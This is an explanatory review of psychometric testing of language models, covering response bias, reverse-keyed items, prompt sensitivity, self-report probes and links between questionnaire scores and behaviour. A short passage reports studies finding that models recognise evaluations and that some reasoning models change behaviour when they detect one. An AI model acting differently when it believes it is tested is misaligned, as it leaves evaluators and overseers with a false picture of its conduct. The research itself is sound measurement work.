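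A researcher who treats the runs as respondents and calculates coefficient alpha would get about 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An alpha of 1 would normally indicate perfect reliability, but the model has no more of an opinion in the second case than in the first. This is the most serious consequence of losing local independence, because reading alpha as reliability assumes that items agree only when they measure the same thing.

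Some models do seem to copy in this way. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) showed models 60 political questions with the yes/no answers of a member of the Swiss parliament, then asked a question about values, such as whether the innocent have anything to fear from state security measures. They averaged each model's predictions over the politicians and repeated this with 50 rewordings of the values question. As a control, they replaced the politicians' answers with random ones. The table shows the standard deviation of the result across rewordings, in percentage points.

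| Model | No earlier answers | Random answers | A politician's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Giving the models earlier answers as examples made every model's responses more stable. In the smallest Llama model and GPT-3.5, random answers increased stability as much as real ones, so the increase in those two models can't come from knowing what the politician believes. Haller and colleagues suggest that these models learn superficial patterns from the examples, such as which words count as answers. Random and real answers also led to different results, sometimes on opposite sides of the human average, even where the responses were about equally stable.

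The base version of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest variation of all, 1.9 points, when the prompt included the politicians' answers. This was because it answered "no" to every question, which it did not do when the researchers shortened the list of examples.

With the largest Llama model, by contrast, a politician's real answers reduced the variation in its answers far more than random ones did. The model also predicted the politician's actual answer 89% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing the majority view, so it must have used the earlier answers to work out what kind of person was responding. A good simulation should do this, but it makes later answers depend on earlier ones just as copying does.

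These results are compatible with those of Tosato and colleagues. Haller and colleagues kept the earlier part of the questionnaire fixed and varied the last question, so copying made the results more stable. When the earlier part varies, copying carries those differences into later answers. Haller and colleagues also found that the last example before the question had a particularly strong influence, which helps explain why item order matters.

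### When the model can tell that it is a test

Earlier items also reveal what the questionnaire is about. In 2024, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues reported in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* that models gave more socially desirable answers as they saw more items together. The explanation is that a personality test is easier to recognize from a page of statements about traits like being talkative than from a single one. People also tend to present themselves well when they know they are being assessed.

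The models in that study are now old, but later work makes the explanation more plausible. According to the literature review in *Don't Ask*, Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and Abdelnabi and Salem found that some reasoning models change their behaviour when they appear to detect an evaluation. Neither result is specifically about personality questionnaires.

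Tosato and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and the three dark traits. Some scores were outside the range typical of people. They asked the items in sequence, so the models may have scored this way partly because earlier items helped them recognise the test. But training a model to be a pleasant assistant would produce the same pattern even if each item were asked separately.

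Many researchers put the whole questionnaire into one prompt. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), for example, the model receives all 24 items of a short Eysenck personality questionnaire at once and returns its answers in a single JSON object. The model still writes the answers one after another, so earlier answers can affect later ones, as they can when items are given one at a time. With this method, the model also has access to every item before it answers the first.

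A researcher could separate the two effects by showing the model the other items without any answers. If the scores still became more desirable, the more likely cause would be that the model recognized the test. If they changed only when the answers were visible too, the earlier answers must have contributed.

### A question can change the state it asks about

Even the first item of a questionnaire is new text that the model processes before answering. This matters most when the answer is supposed to describe the model's current state. For example, Anthropic has asked its models to rate their own sentiment in its welfare assessments.

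*Don't Ask* tested such ratings in its eight models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every turn of the conversations, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They calculated the rating from the probabilities of the ten digits:

rating = 0 · P(0) + 1 · P(1) + … + 9 · P(9)

The researchers compared the model's rating with their probes of its internal activity. They read each probe twice, first over the model's reply before the question and then at the start of its answer. Afterwards they deleted the question and the rating, so later turns were unaffected.

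Across all models and all four states, probe readings taken before the question explained 1.0% of the variance in ratings within conversations (a correlation of roughly 0.1), and readings taken after it explained 8.4% (roughly 0.3). Over the ten turns, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points, while the wellbeing probe reading taken before the question fell.

One reason is that the question itself shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with when the conversation continued without it. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as far. Asking for a rating seems to put the model into a different internal state whether or not the question mentions feelings.

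An intervention in one of the models, Llama 3B, gives stronger evidence than these correlations. The researchers pushed the model's activations along a probe's direction, either only before the question or from the question onwards. The early push moved the probe's reading by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation but barely changed the ratings, except those for focus. The later push produced 68% to 104% of the effect of pushing throughout.

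A happiness rating of 7 is poor evidence that the model was in a happy state while writing its previous reply. The model seems to work out the number mostly when it gets the question, and the number is only weakly related to its state during that reply. Asking the model how it had felt during the reply helped very little.

Even after the question, the probe explains only 8.4% of the variance, and part of that may be circular, because the researchers read the probe at the same step that produces the digit. The probes may also measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than an underlying internal state. The models were small, and none could reason before giving a number. Some self-reports may work better. *Don't Ask* cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model forms its confidence in an answer while writing the answer and retains it until someone asks.

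The problem is less severe for a value questionnaire. If a model ranks benevolence first, the claim is usually about how it tends to answer, so it doesn't matter much whether the ranking existed before the question. But asking each item in a fresh context can't remove that item's effect on its own answer.

### Separate items or one continuous interview

The table compares the three ways of giving a questionnaire. In each case, the model also sees any system prompt or earlier conversation.

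| Method | What the model sees at item 20 of 40 | Why its answers may agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts | Item 20 | The prompt or the model's training favours similar answers |
| One by one | Items 1 to 20 and 19 answers | Also inference from earlier answers, or copying |
| All at once | All 40 items and 19 answers | Also knowledge of what the whole questionnaire measures |

To describe a model's default values, it is better to ask each item in a fresh context, because agreement between the answers is then evidence of a shared cause. That cause may still be a preference for one end of the scale, which is part of how the model handles the answer format.

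Fresh contexts have a drawback when the model has to simulate people. If the prompt asks for "a randomly selected adult", each of the forty items may go to a different imaginary adult. If half of a population would answer ten items with 2 and the other half with 4, a simulation in fresh contexts gets the average right but mixes the two kinds of people within every questionnaire. The mean scores over the ten items then have a standard deviation of 0.32 instead of 1, and the items don't correlate. Sequential administration could reproduce the average, the spread and the correlations, since the first answer would settle which kind of person is responding.

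These figures match those for the model that had no opinion and copied its first answer. When questions are asked in sequence, the scores alone therefore can't show whether the answers reflect a consistent person or a repeated guess.

A possible compromise is to write a detailed description of each simulated person first, then ask each item in a separate copy of the same context, much as Kovač and colleagues did in 2024. Every item is then put to the same described person, and earlier answers can't affect later ones. But details the description leaves out can still vary from item to item.

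If researchers need a continuous interview, they can test for copying by changing an earlier answer, as Armstrong did. In the PVQ-40, they could set the answer to one benevolence item to "very much like me" or "not like me at all", then compare how the model answers another benevolence item and a hedonism item. A model that infers what the person is like should change its answer mainly on benevolence. If both answers move towards the planted one by the same amount, the model is probably copying a position on the scale. Centering would not correct for this, because copying between items about different values pulls all the answers together and flattens the profile.

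The same concern applies to repeated questionnaires. In *Stable Personas*, the self-reports of strongly expressed personas rose by only 0.2 points on average between turns 6 and 18, while observers' ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the prompt format. If a model's answers from turn 6 are still in its context, it can repeat them at turn 18 however much its behaviour has changed. Deleting each questionnaire before the conversation continues, as in *Don't Ask*, prevents this.

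## Whether a model answers the content of an item or its format

Asking each item in a fresh context removes the earlier conversation and answers, but every item still comes with an answer scale. Suppose a model gives the statement "I worry about things" a 4, where 5 means full agreement. It may have responded to the statement's content, or it may give a 4 to almost any statement. The second possibility is a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one option regardless of the item's content.

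To guard against respondents who agree with items regardless of content, psychologists include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. In a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. If someone agrees equally with both, their answers don't show whether they are nervous or calm.

### Separating the trait from the bias

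Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a respondent's answer x to an item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level on the trait, b is the respondent's bias, and ε is the noise in that one answer. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A high trait level therefore raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

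Over many items, the noise roughly averages out. If F is the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, a model's mean answer is 4 on items worded toward the trait and 3 on reverse-worded items. Its trait level is 3 + (4 − 3)/2 = 3.5, slightly above the midpoint. Its bias is (4 + 3)/2 − 3 = 0.5, which means it adds half a point to every answer.

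The usual scoring doesn't separate the two. The scorer flips the answers to the reverse-keyed items, so that a 5 becomes a 1, and averages everything. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the result is

score = θ + (1 − 2p) · b

Our model scores 4.0 with only forward-keyed items, 3.5 with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and 3.0 with only reverse-keyed items. The same model can therefore look fairly neurotic or average, depending on which items the questionnaire contains.

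### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models the IPIP-NEO-300, a personality inventory with 60 statements for each of the Big Five traits, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models have public weights and 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten are proprietary and include three Claude models, three GPT-5.4 models and one Gemini model. The researchers gave the models no persona, presented each statement in a fresh context, and switched off random sampling.

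They then asked how F and R vary together across respondents. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R. If they differ mostly in bias, F and R will rise and fall together. With enough items, the correlation between them is

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias across respondents and σ_θ² the variance of the trait. Rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

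bias share = σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 statements. Without them, the correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74, so the bias share only drops to about 78% to 87%. The correlations also hardly changed when the researchers left out the many reverse-keyed items that contain a "not", so language models' unreliable handling of negation doesn't explain the result either.

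Some models tend to give high answers and others low ones. Training that rewards models for agreeing with users can't fully explain this, because it would push all of them towards agreement. Meyer and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

Among the open models, bigger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlation between size and bias was only −0.14 to −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. Averaged over the personality inventory and several measures of risk-taking, absolute bias was 0.48 for the open models, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues prefer to compare models with the average person because averaging removes noise, but it also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions, which makes the standard harsh. When they compared the proprietary models with individual people on the personality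 inventory, the models' typical bias was the same as people's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as large for openness and extraversion.

### How much of the bias reaches the score

The 81% to 90% figure is for answers before scoring. Scoring flips the reverse-keyed items, which cancels most of the bias on a balanced questionnaire. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so p = 0.45 and only a tenth of each model's bias remains in its score. The table applies the scoring formula to a group of models with a bias share of 84% and ignores noise.

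| Reverse-keyed items | Bias left in each score | Variation in scores due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 84% |
| 25% | Half | 57% |
| 45% | A tenth | 5% |
| 50% | None | 0% |

On the inventory that produced the headline figure, bias explains very little of the difference between two models' neuroticism scores. The paper's title fairly describes the many questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, but overstates the problem for balanced ones. Balanced questionnaires have another weakness, because the remaining differences between models are small and may be mostly noise.

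The PVQ-40 has no reverse-keyed items, since a higher answer always counts towards the value. Centering can also correct for a bias towards high or low answers, if the bias is the same for every item and the answers aren't already at the end of the scale. If a model already answers the benevolence items with a 6, the highest option, a bias towards high answers would raise its power score but not its benevolence score, which would narrow the gap between them. Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and risk-taking, so it isn't known whether their results extend to value questionnaires.

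### Items that agree for the wrong reason

Bias also distorts reliability. In terms of the average correlation r̄ between the k items of a scale, coefficient alpha is

α = k · r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) · r̄]

Items can correlate because they measure the same trait or because the same bias affects the answers to all of them. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments (scales or tasks that each measure one trait). These were the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which were choices between lotteries. On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as good to excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was sometimes negative.

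Suppose respondents differ only in bias, and a scale has five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items. After the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, items keyed the same way correlate at +1 and items keyed in opposite ways correlate at −1. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are keyed the same way and 25 are keyed in opposite ways, so the average correlation is −5/45, or about −0.11.

Across the 29 instruments, the models' answers were less consistent when the share of reverse-keyed items was higher (r = −0.95). Among people, the correlation was −0.41. One can therefore predict how consistent the models will look almost entirely from this share, without knowing what the instrument measures. The pattern was much the same in all ten prompting conditions, which varied whether earlier items stayed in the context, how the researchers read the answer, and the direction of the scale.

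A long scale can have an acceptable alpha even when the average correlation between its items (r̄) is very low. With 60 items, an r̄ of only 0.05 gives an alpha of 0.76. But a high alpha on a scale without reverse-keyed items is almost no evidence that a group of models has the trait.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reported early signs of this. It compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people on a 50-item inventory. It measured agree bias, which is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items after flipping, or 2b in the notation above. Agree bias was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's figure was higher than that of 89% of people.

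Sühr and colleagues also tested the factor structure, the way items group together when their answers correlate. In human data, the 60 items of the second Big Five Inventory form five groups, one for each trait. When the models answered as 100 different personas, none reproduced these groups. Yet with earlier items in the context, alpha was 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people.

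The results are more mixed on the comparative fit index, the measure used on the leaderboard. When all items for a trait are assumed to reflect a single factor, the index is only 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4. Splitting each trait into three narrower parts, as the inventory's designers intended, raised the index to 0.90 for people but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-4.

They conclude that the inventory lacks measurement invariance between people and models. Measurement invariance means that respondents with the same trait level give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to:

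P(x | θ, person) = P(x | θ, model)

Without it, a score of 4 can indicate different trait levels in a model and a person. The personas may have contributed to the failure, because their few sentences, such as "I am a vegan" and "I practice yoga daily", tell a model very little about how neurotic the person is. Prompts that name a priority can bring out the expected structure, as the value anchors of Rozen and colleagues did for Schwartz's circle.

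*MindShift* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire with built-in checks on careless answering. Models that passed, by the human standard, a check that detects contradictory answers to related items had high alphas, and the results of those that failed were untrustworthy. When the prompt pushed large instruction-trained models towards or away from a trait, their scores moved in the expected direction in at least 95% of cases. This shows that these models can connect the items with the trait when a prompt points them to it, but it is weaker evidence about their answers without such a prompt, which Meyer and colleagues examined.

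### Whether a high bias share rules out a disposition

The bias share is the fraction of the variation between models that comes from bias, so it can be high simply because the models have similar traits. Developers train most assistants to be friendly, careful and calm. Suppose the agreeableness levels of a group of models average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their biases have a standard deviation of 0.3. The bias share is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%, even though every model is clearly agreeable. Reliability has the same limitation.

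To find out whether one particular model has a disposition to answer in a certain way, we should look at its own trait estimate and ask how far it is from the midpoint. Take the model with means of 4 and 3, and suppose that it answered 30 items of each kind and that its answers within each kind have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of its trait estimate is then

√(1/30 + 1/30) / 2 ≈ 0.13

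Its estimate of 3.5 is almost four standard errors above the midpoint. This model has a bias of half a point, but it also responds to the content of the items.

Meyer and colleagues report that the 56 models cluster near the midpoint on all five traits, which does not suggest that most of them are like the agreeable group in the example. If training had given them a shared profile, their estimates should be well above the midpoint for agreeableness and well below it for neuroticism.

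Some trait estimates fall at the midpoint because of how they are calculated. A model that answers every statement with a 4 has F = R = 4, which gives a trait estimate of exactly 3 and a bias of 1. A midpoint estimate can therefore come from a model that ignores the content or from one that reads each item and rates itself as average. A middling answer may even be the most sensible one for some items, such as "I like to go to parties", which Meyer and colleagues mention as a statement that presupposes a body and a will.

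The more capable models could still share a profile. Half of the open models are small, with at most 7.5 billion parameters, and ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions. The much larger models that Tosato and colleagues tested looked more agreeable and less neurotic, perhaps partly because they recognised the test. If a model presents itself as agreeable because that is desirable, it would agree with the flattering statements and reject the unflattering ones, so the equations above would count this as trait rather than bias.

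Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions. They have strong evidence that ranking models by their scores on mostly forward-keyed questionnaires is unsafe, but much less evidence about whether Claude, for example, reliably describes itself as calm. Determining that would require Claude's trait estimates with their standard errors, preferably from several balanced inventories.

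### Letters and positions

A preference for high numbers is only one way in which the format can determine an answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied the preference for an option's letter. They put 25 questions from the US census bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and varied which answer stood beside which letter. With k options, they define

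A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

For a question with four options, a model with no preference for A chooses it in 25% of the options' possible orders. A model that chooses A in 60% of them has an A-bias of 0.35. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the different orders of the options. Models without instruction training gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question, so the earlier differences between these models had come almost entirely from the options' letters and positions. Instruction-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but still did not resemble the population's. GPT-4, the closest match, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

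This produces a misleading result in studies of which social group a model "represents", because a model that splits its answers evenly will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided.

The census questions are an unusual test, however, because they concern facts such as the respondent's sex and health insurance, which a model without a persona doesn't have. An even split is arguably the right response. A model trained to be helpful might still answer consistently when asked whether it resembles someone who cares about other people.

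When researchers shuffle the options, as Kovač and colleagues did, a preference for a letter pulls every item towards the middle of the scale, even if the model follows it only some of the time. Suppose a model picks by letter in a fraction q of cases and by content otherwise. On the six-point scale of the PVQ-40, the average answer to an item after shuffling is

(1 − q) · x + q · 3.5

where x is the answer based on content. With q = 0.4, a 6 becomes a 5.0 and a 1 becomes a 2.0, so the distance between the two shrinks from 5 points to 3. The order of priorities survives, but the model seems to hold its values less strongly than it would if it ignored the letters.

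It is less clear whether an option's letter or its position in the list matters more. Researchers can separate the two by listing the letters out of alphabetical order. *GYROval* (2026) cites one such experiment, in which the letter mattered more, and other work that found a preference for later options. It describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed. Neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor letting it reason first removes the bias. For models that researchers can access only through a company's interface, *GYROval* describes shuffling the options as the only remedy left.

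For rating scales, Meyer and colleagues propose the simpler method of reversing the scale's direction on half the items. Reversing it on all of them didn't help, because any bias still affected every item in the same way. Nobody has yet tested the half-reversed version, which would cancel a preference for a certain number or position, but not a preference for the word "agree".

### Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning

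The instruction around the item can vary too. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of such variation with that of changing the persona. They used five personas and five versions of each of four components: the persona's description, the instruction, the item and the symbols for the options (1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5). This gave 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts per item. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad.

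For each prompt, they recorded the probabilities of the five answers. They compared two sets of probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of scale steps needed to turn one set into the other. Moving all the probability from 3 to 4 gives a distance of 1, and moving half of it gives 0.5. On the Big Five Inventory, answers to two equivalent prompts with the same persona differed by 0.50 to 1.05 steps on average, depending on the model. In most models, the instruction and the option symbols affected the answers more than the wording of the item or the persona.

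To compare these effects with the persona's, the researchers calculated how much of the total variation each component explains on its own, written R². They then defined

artifact share = (sum of R² for the four components) / (that sum + R² for the persona)

Suppose the instruction explains 12% of the variation, the option symbols 10%, the item's wording 5%, the persona's wording 3%, and the persona itself 20%. The artifact share is 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. It leaves out the other half of the variation, which comes from combinations of components, such as an instruction that changes answers only when the options are labeled with Roman numerals.

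The persona explained almost nothing in the smallest models and more in larger ones, but even at 14 billion parameters, the artifact share exceeded 50% for some items of the Big Five Inventory. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80% and 100% in most models.

A 50% share for the artifacts is less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts four artifacts together against the persona alone. If all five components explained the same amount, the artifacts' share would be 80%. It exceeds 50% when the artifacts each explain, on average, more than a quarter as much as the persona does.

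The result also depends on how much the personas differ from one another. One persona is a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and mentoring and puts off reviewing her finances. These details are little help in judging whether she manipulates people, so unsurprisingly, such personas made little difference on a test of dark traits. Five personas ranging from very honest to very manipulative would have lowered the artifact share, even if the models were just as sensitive to the instruction. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the thin personas may have exaggerated the problem.

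Some of the versions also differ in meaning. One rewording of the 28-year-old persona changes the neglected paperwork to financial struggle and economic pressure, which could reasonably raise her neuroticism. This hardly matters, because rewording the persona had little effect overall. The instructions had a larger effect, and their meaning varies too. One tells the model to match its description, while another mentions liking to spend time with others as an example, which might influence answers about extraversion. The option symbols provide the cleanest evidence, because replacing A to E with 1 to 5 can't change what the question means.

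The study included no large or proprietary models and no people, so we can't tell how much of the variation is specific to models. Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging a persona's answers over all versions of the prompt.

### Forced answers and the scoring method

Some of this sensitivity might come from the way researchers read the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make this case for tests of knowledge and reasoning. They gave seven models six such tests, each with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method compares the probabilities of the answer options, much as Schwager and colleagues do. As an alternative, Hua, Tang and colleagues let the models answer freely and had another language model judge whether each answer was correct.

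Under the first method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small Google model, on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the second, the standard deviation was 0.005. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the template came from scoring correct answers as wrong because they weren't in the expected form.

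The objection applies only partly to questionnaires. A value item has no correct answer for a judge to look for. Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. People checked 300 of the questions by hand and found that 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Such changes barely affect an average over many questions, but a value score may be based on three or four items.

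There is also direct evidence that the scoring method isn't the main cause. Meyer and colleagues read the open models' answers from both probabilities and generated text, and found the link between reverse-keyed items and consistency with both methods. Schwager and colleagues found that the two largest Qwen models put almost all their probability on valid options, so very little was lost in scoring, yet switching between equivalent prompts still changed their answers by about 0.6 steps. But all these methods require the model to choose a point on the scale, which it might not do otherwise.

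Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how models respond when they aren't required to choose an option. They gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. When the prompt only listed the options, four models never chose one, and the most compliant model chose one for 76% of the statements. In a sample of the other replies, 95% said that the model couldn't express an opinion, and most of these gave arguments on both sides.

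Earlier studies had therefore added an instruction to choose, but its effect varied widely. GPT-3.5 usually complied, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction but stopped answering when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job. If a model declines to choose by default, a forced answer is weak evidence of its opinion.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write freely, for instance a blog post that takes a clear stance on the statement. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing, and its labels almost always matched those of the human annotators. This method is close to the one Hua and colleagues recommend, and it made the answers somewhat more stable. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements across ten wordings of the multiple-choice prompt, but on 13 across ten writing tasks. Mistral's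 count fell from 14 to 10. The scoring method and the forced choice may therefore explain some of the instability in these two models, which are now old, but much of it remained.

The two formats also led to different opinions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement changed in the other direction. A bias towards agreement in the multiple-choice format, like the one Sühr and colleagues measured in an earlier version of GPT-3.5, would explain this pattern. But free text may also be biased, since 79% of the texts in a hand-checked sample disagreed with the statement. To tell the two biases apart, the researchers could have added the opposite of each statement and checked whether the models rejected both.

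## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

A model's benevolence score is reliable if it stays the same after any unrelated conversation, in any order of items and with any labels on the options. Someone deciding whether to let the model advise patients would still need to know whether it treats people better than a model with a lower score. To find out, researchers also measure behavior, such as how much money the model gives away in a game or how it replies to a user in trouble, and check whether this correlates with the questionnaire scores.

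A language model completes both questionnaires and behavioural tasks in text, so its self-report and behaviour are harder to distinguish than a person's. A model that chooses how many coins to give away is in a sense acting, but it is also answering another multiple-choice question. Results are more useful when the task resembles what users ask models to do.

### Coins for a beggar

Kovač and colleagues (2024) added three tasks to the PVQ-40. In the donation task, a model playing a Tolkien character decided how many coins, from 0 to 10, to give each of 100 beggars, who differed in name, gender and fictional race. In the stealing task, the character found a bag with the owner's name on it and could keep it, leave it with a bartender or return it. In the religion task, a simulated famous person drew up a schedule and decided how much time to spend on religious practice.

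As they had with the value scores, the researchers checked whether the simulated people kept the same rank order from one conversation topic to the next. The highest stability was 0.31 for donations (Mixtral), 0.16 for stealing (GPT-3.5) and 0.68 for religion (Qwen-72B).

In the more stable models, as expected, characters with higher universalism and benevolence scores gave more coins, and those with higher power and achievement scores gave fewer, but the correlations stayed below 0.3. However, two unstable measurements can't correlate strongly even if the link between them is perfect. Under the standard correction for measurement error, the maximum correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If we treat Mixtral's stability of 0.43 for values and 0.31 for donations as reliabilities, the maximum is about 0.37, so a correlation just under 0.3 is not far below it.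 The true maximum may be higher, because the researchers compared scores and donations after conversations on the same topic, which could have affected both in the same way. Still, the correlations may be weak mostly because these old models played their characters inconsistently.

Even a high correlation would not have shown whether a model's own default scores predict its behaviour. A model trained on text about Sauron can portray him with a high power score and a small donation because both fit his reputation. The correlation would then show only that the model portrays characters consistently.

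### Broad traits and single acts

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested twelve instruction-tuned models as themselves, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. Then they did tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
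- In a test of social bias, they matched names from different social groups with positive or negative words.
- In an honesty task, they stated how confident they were in factual answers, and then did so again on review.
- In a sycophancy task, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the same direction as in people, about what chance would produce. Prompting models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply but hardly changed their sycophancy.

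The weak associations are less informative than they seem because the runs within each model differed only in the system prompt, the amount of randomness in sampling, and chance. A stable trait would hardly vary between such runs, so most of the difference in scores would be noise, which can't predict choices in a separate card game. The persona experiment is better evidence because it deliberately created a large difference in scores.

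But other personas do change behaviour. In a pilot for *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), researchers gave simulated agents personas at five levels of risk-taking and estimated each agent's appetite for risk from its choices. Personas that described an attitude to risk moved this estimate across its full range, and Big Five personas moved it across just over half. The pilot had only ten agents per level, but it suggests that a persona affects behaviour more when it describes the tendency that matters for the task.

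Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which correlations between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. At 0.20, the trait explains 4% of the variation in the behaviour. The rest depends on the situation, other traits and chance.

Averaging over many acts improves the prediction because much of the chance cancels out. If a trait correlates with single acts at r₁, and the acts correlate with one another at r̄, then its correlation with the average of n acts is

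rₙ = r₁ · √n / √(1 + (n − 1) · r̄)

If a trait correlates at 0.20 with a single act, and the acts correlate with each other at 0.10 on average, the trait correlates at 0.53 with the average of twenty acts. A fair test of a broad trait in a model therefore also needs behaviour averaged over many occasions.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, came close to such a test. They analysed 27,803 records of AI agents, from 80 models, working on tasks such as software engineering and research. They counted the agents' actions at each step and the kinds of words the agents used. They kept only features that were consistent within a task, carried over to other tasks and differed between models, then condensed these into six behavioural traits, such as "planful" and "energetic".

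These traits were almost unrelated to the models' Big Five scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and extraversion correlated with energetic behaviour at 0.07 (p = 0.58). This p-value implies that the comparison involved about 65 models. With that many, unrelated measurements would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.10 by chance.

The 95% confidence interval for the extraversion correlation is roughly −0.18 to 0.31. This includes the 0.20 typical of single acts in people but excludes the value of about 0.5 for averaged acts in the example. An extravert's notes on a software bug may not sound any more energetic than an introvert's, however, so the low correlation may partly come from a poor match between trait and behaviour.

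### Asking about the behaviour itself

A questionnaire can be more specific. The theory of planned behaviour, which is established in psychology, holds that the best guide to what someone will do is their intention to do that particular thing in that particular setting. Kocielnik and colleagues put the correlation between people's intentions and behaviour at about 0.47. They wrote items about such intentions for models, for example asking whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, and used them with eleven models on largely the same four tasks.

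Each model did each task about 54 times. The runs differed in the system prompt, the randomness settings and which of two opposite policies the questionnaire asked about, such as avoiding losses or pursuing gains. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in half of the experiment and in separate conversations in the other half. The table shows the average correlation within a model between its behaviour and its self-report, which is its attitude for the honesty task and its intention for the others. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

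| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the researchers pooled all their self-report measures for the first three tasks, including some not shown in the table, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure. Correlations for the Big Five never exceeded 0.07 on these tasks under the same conditions, so matching the items to the task makes a large difference.

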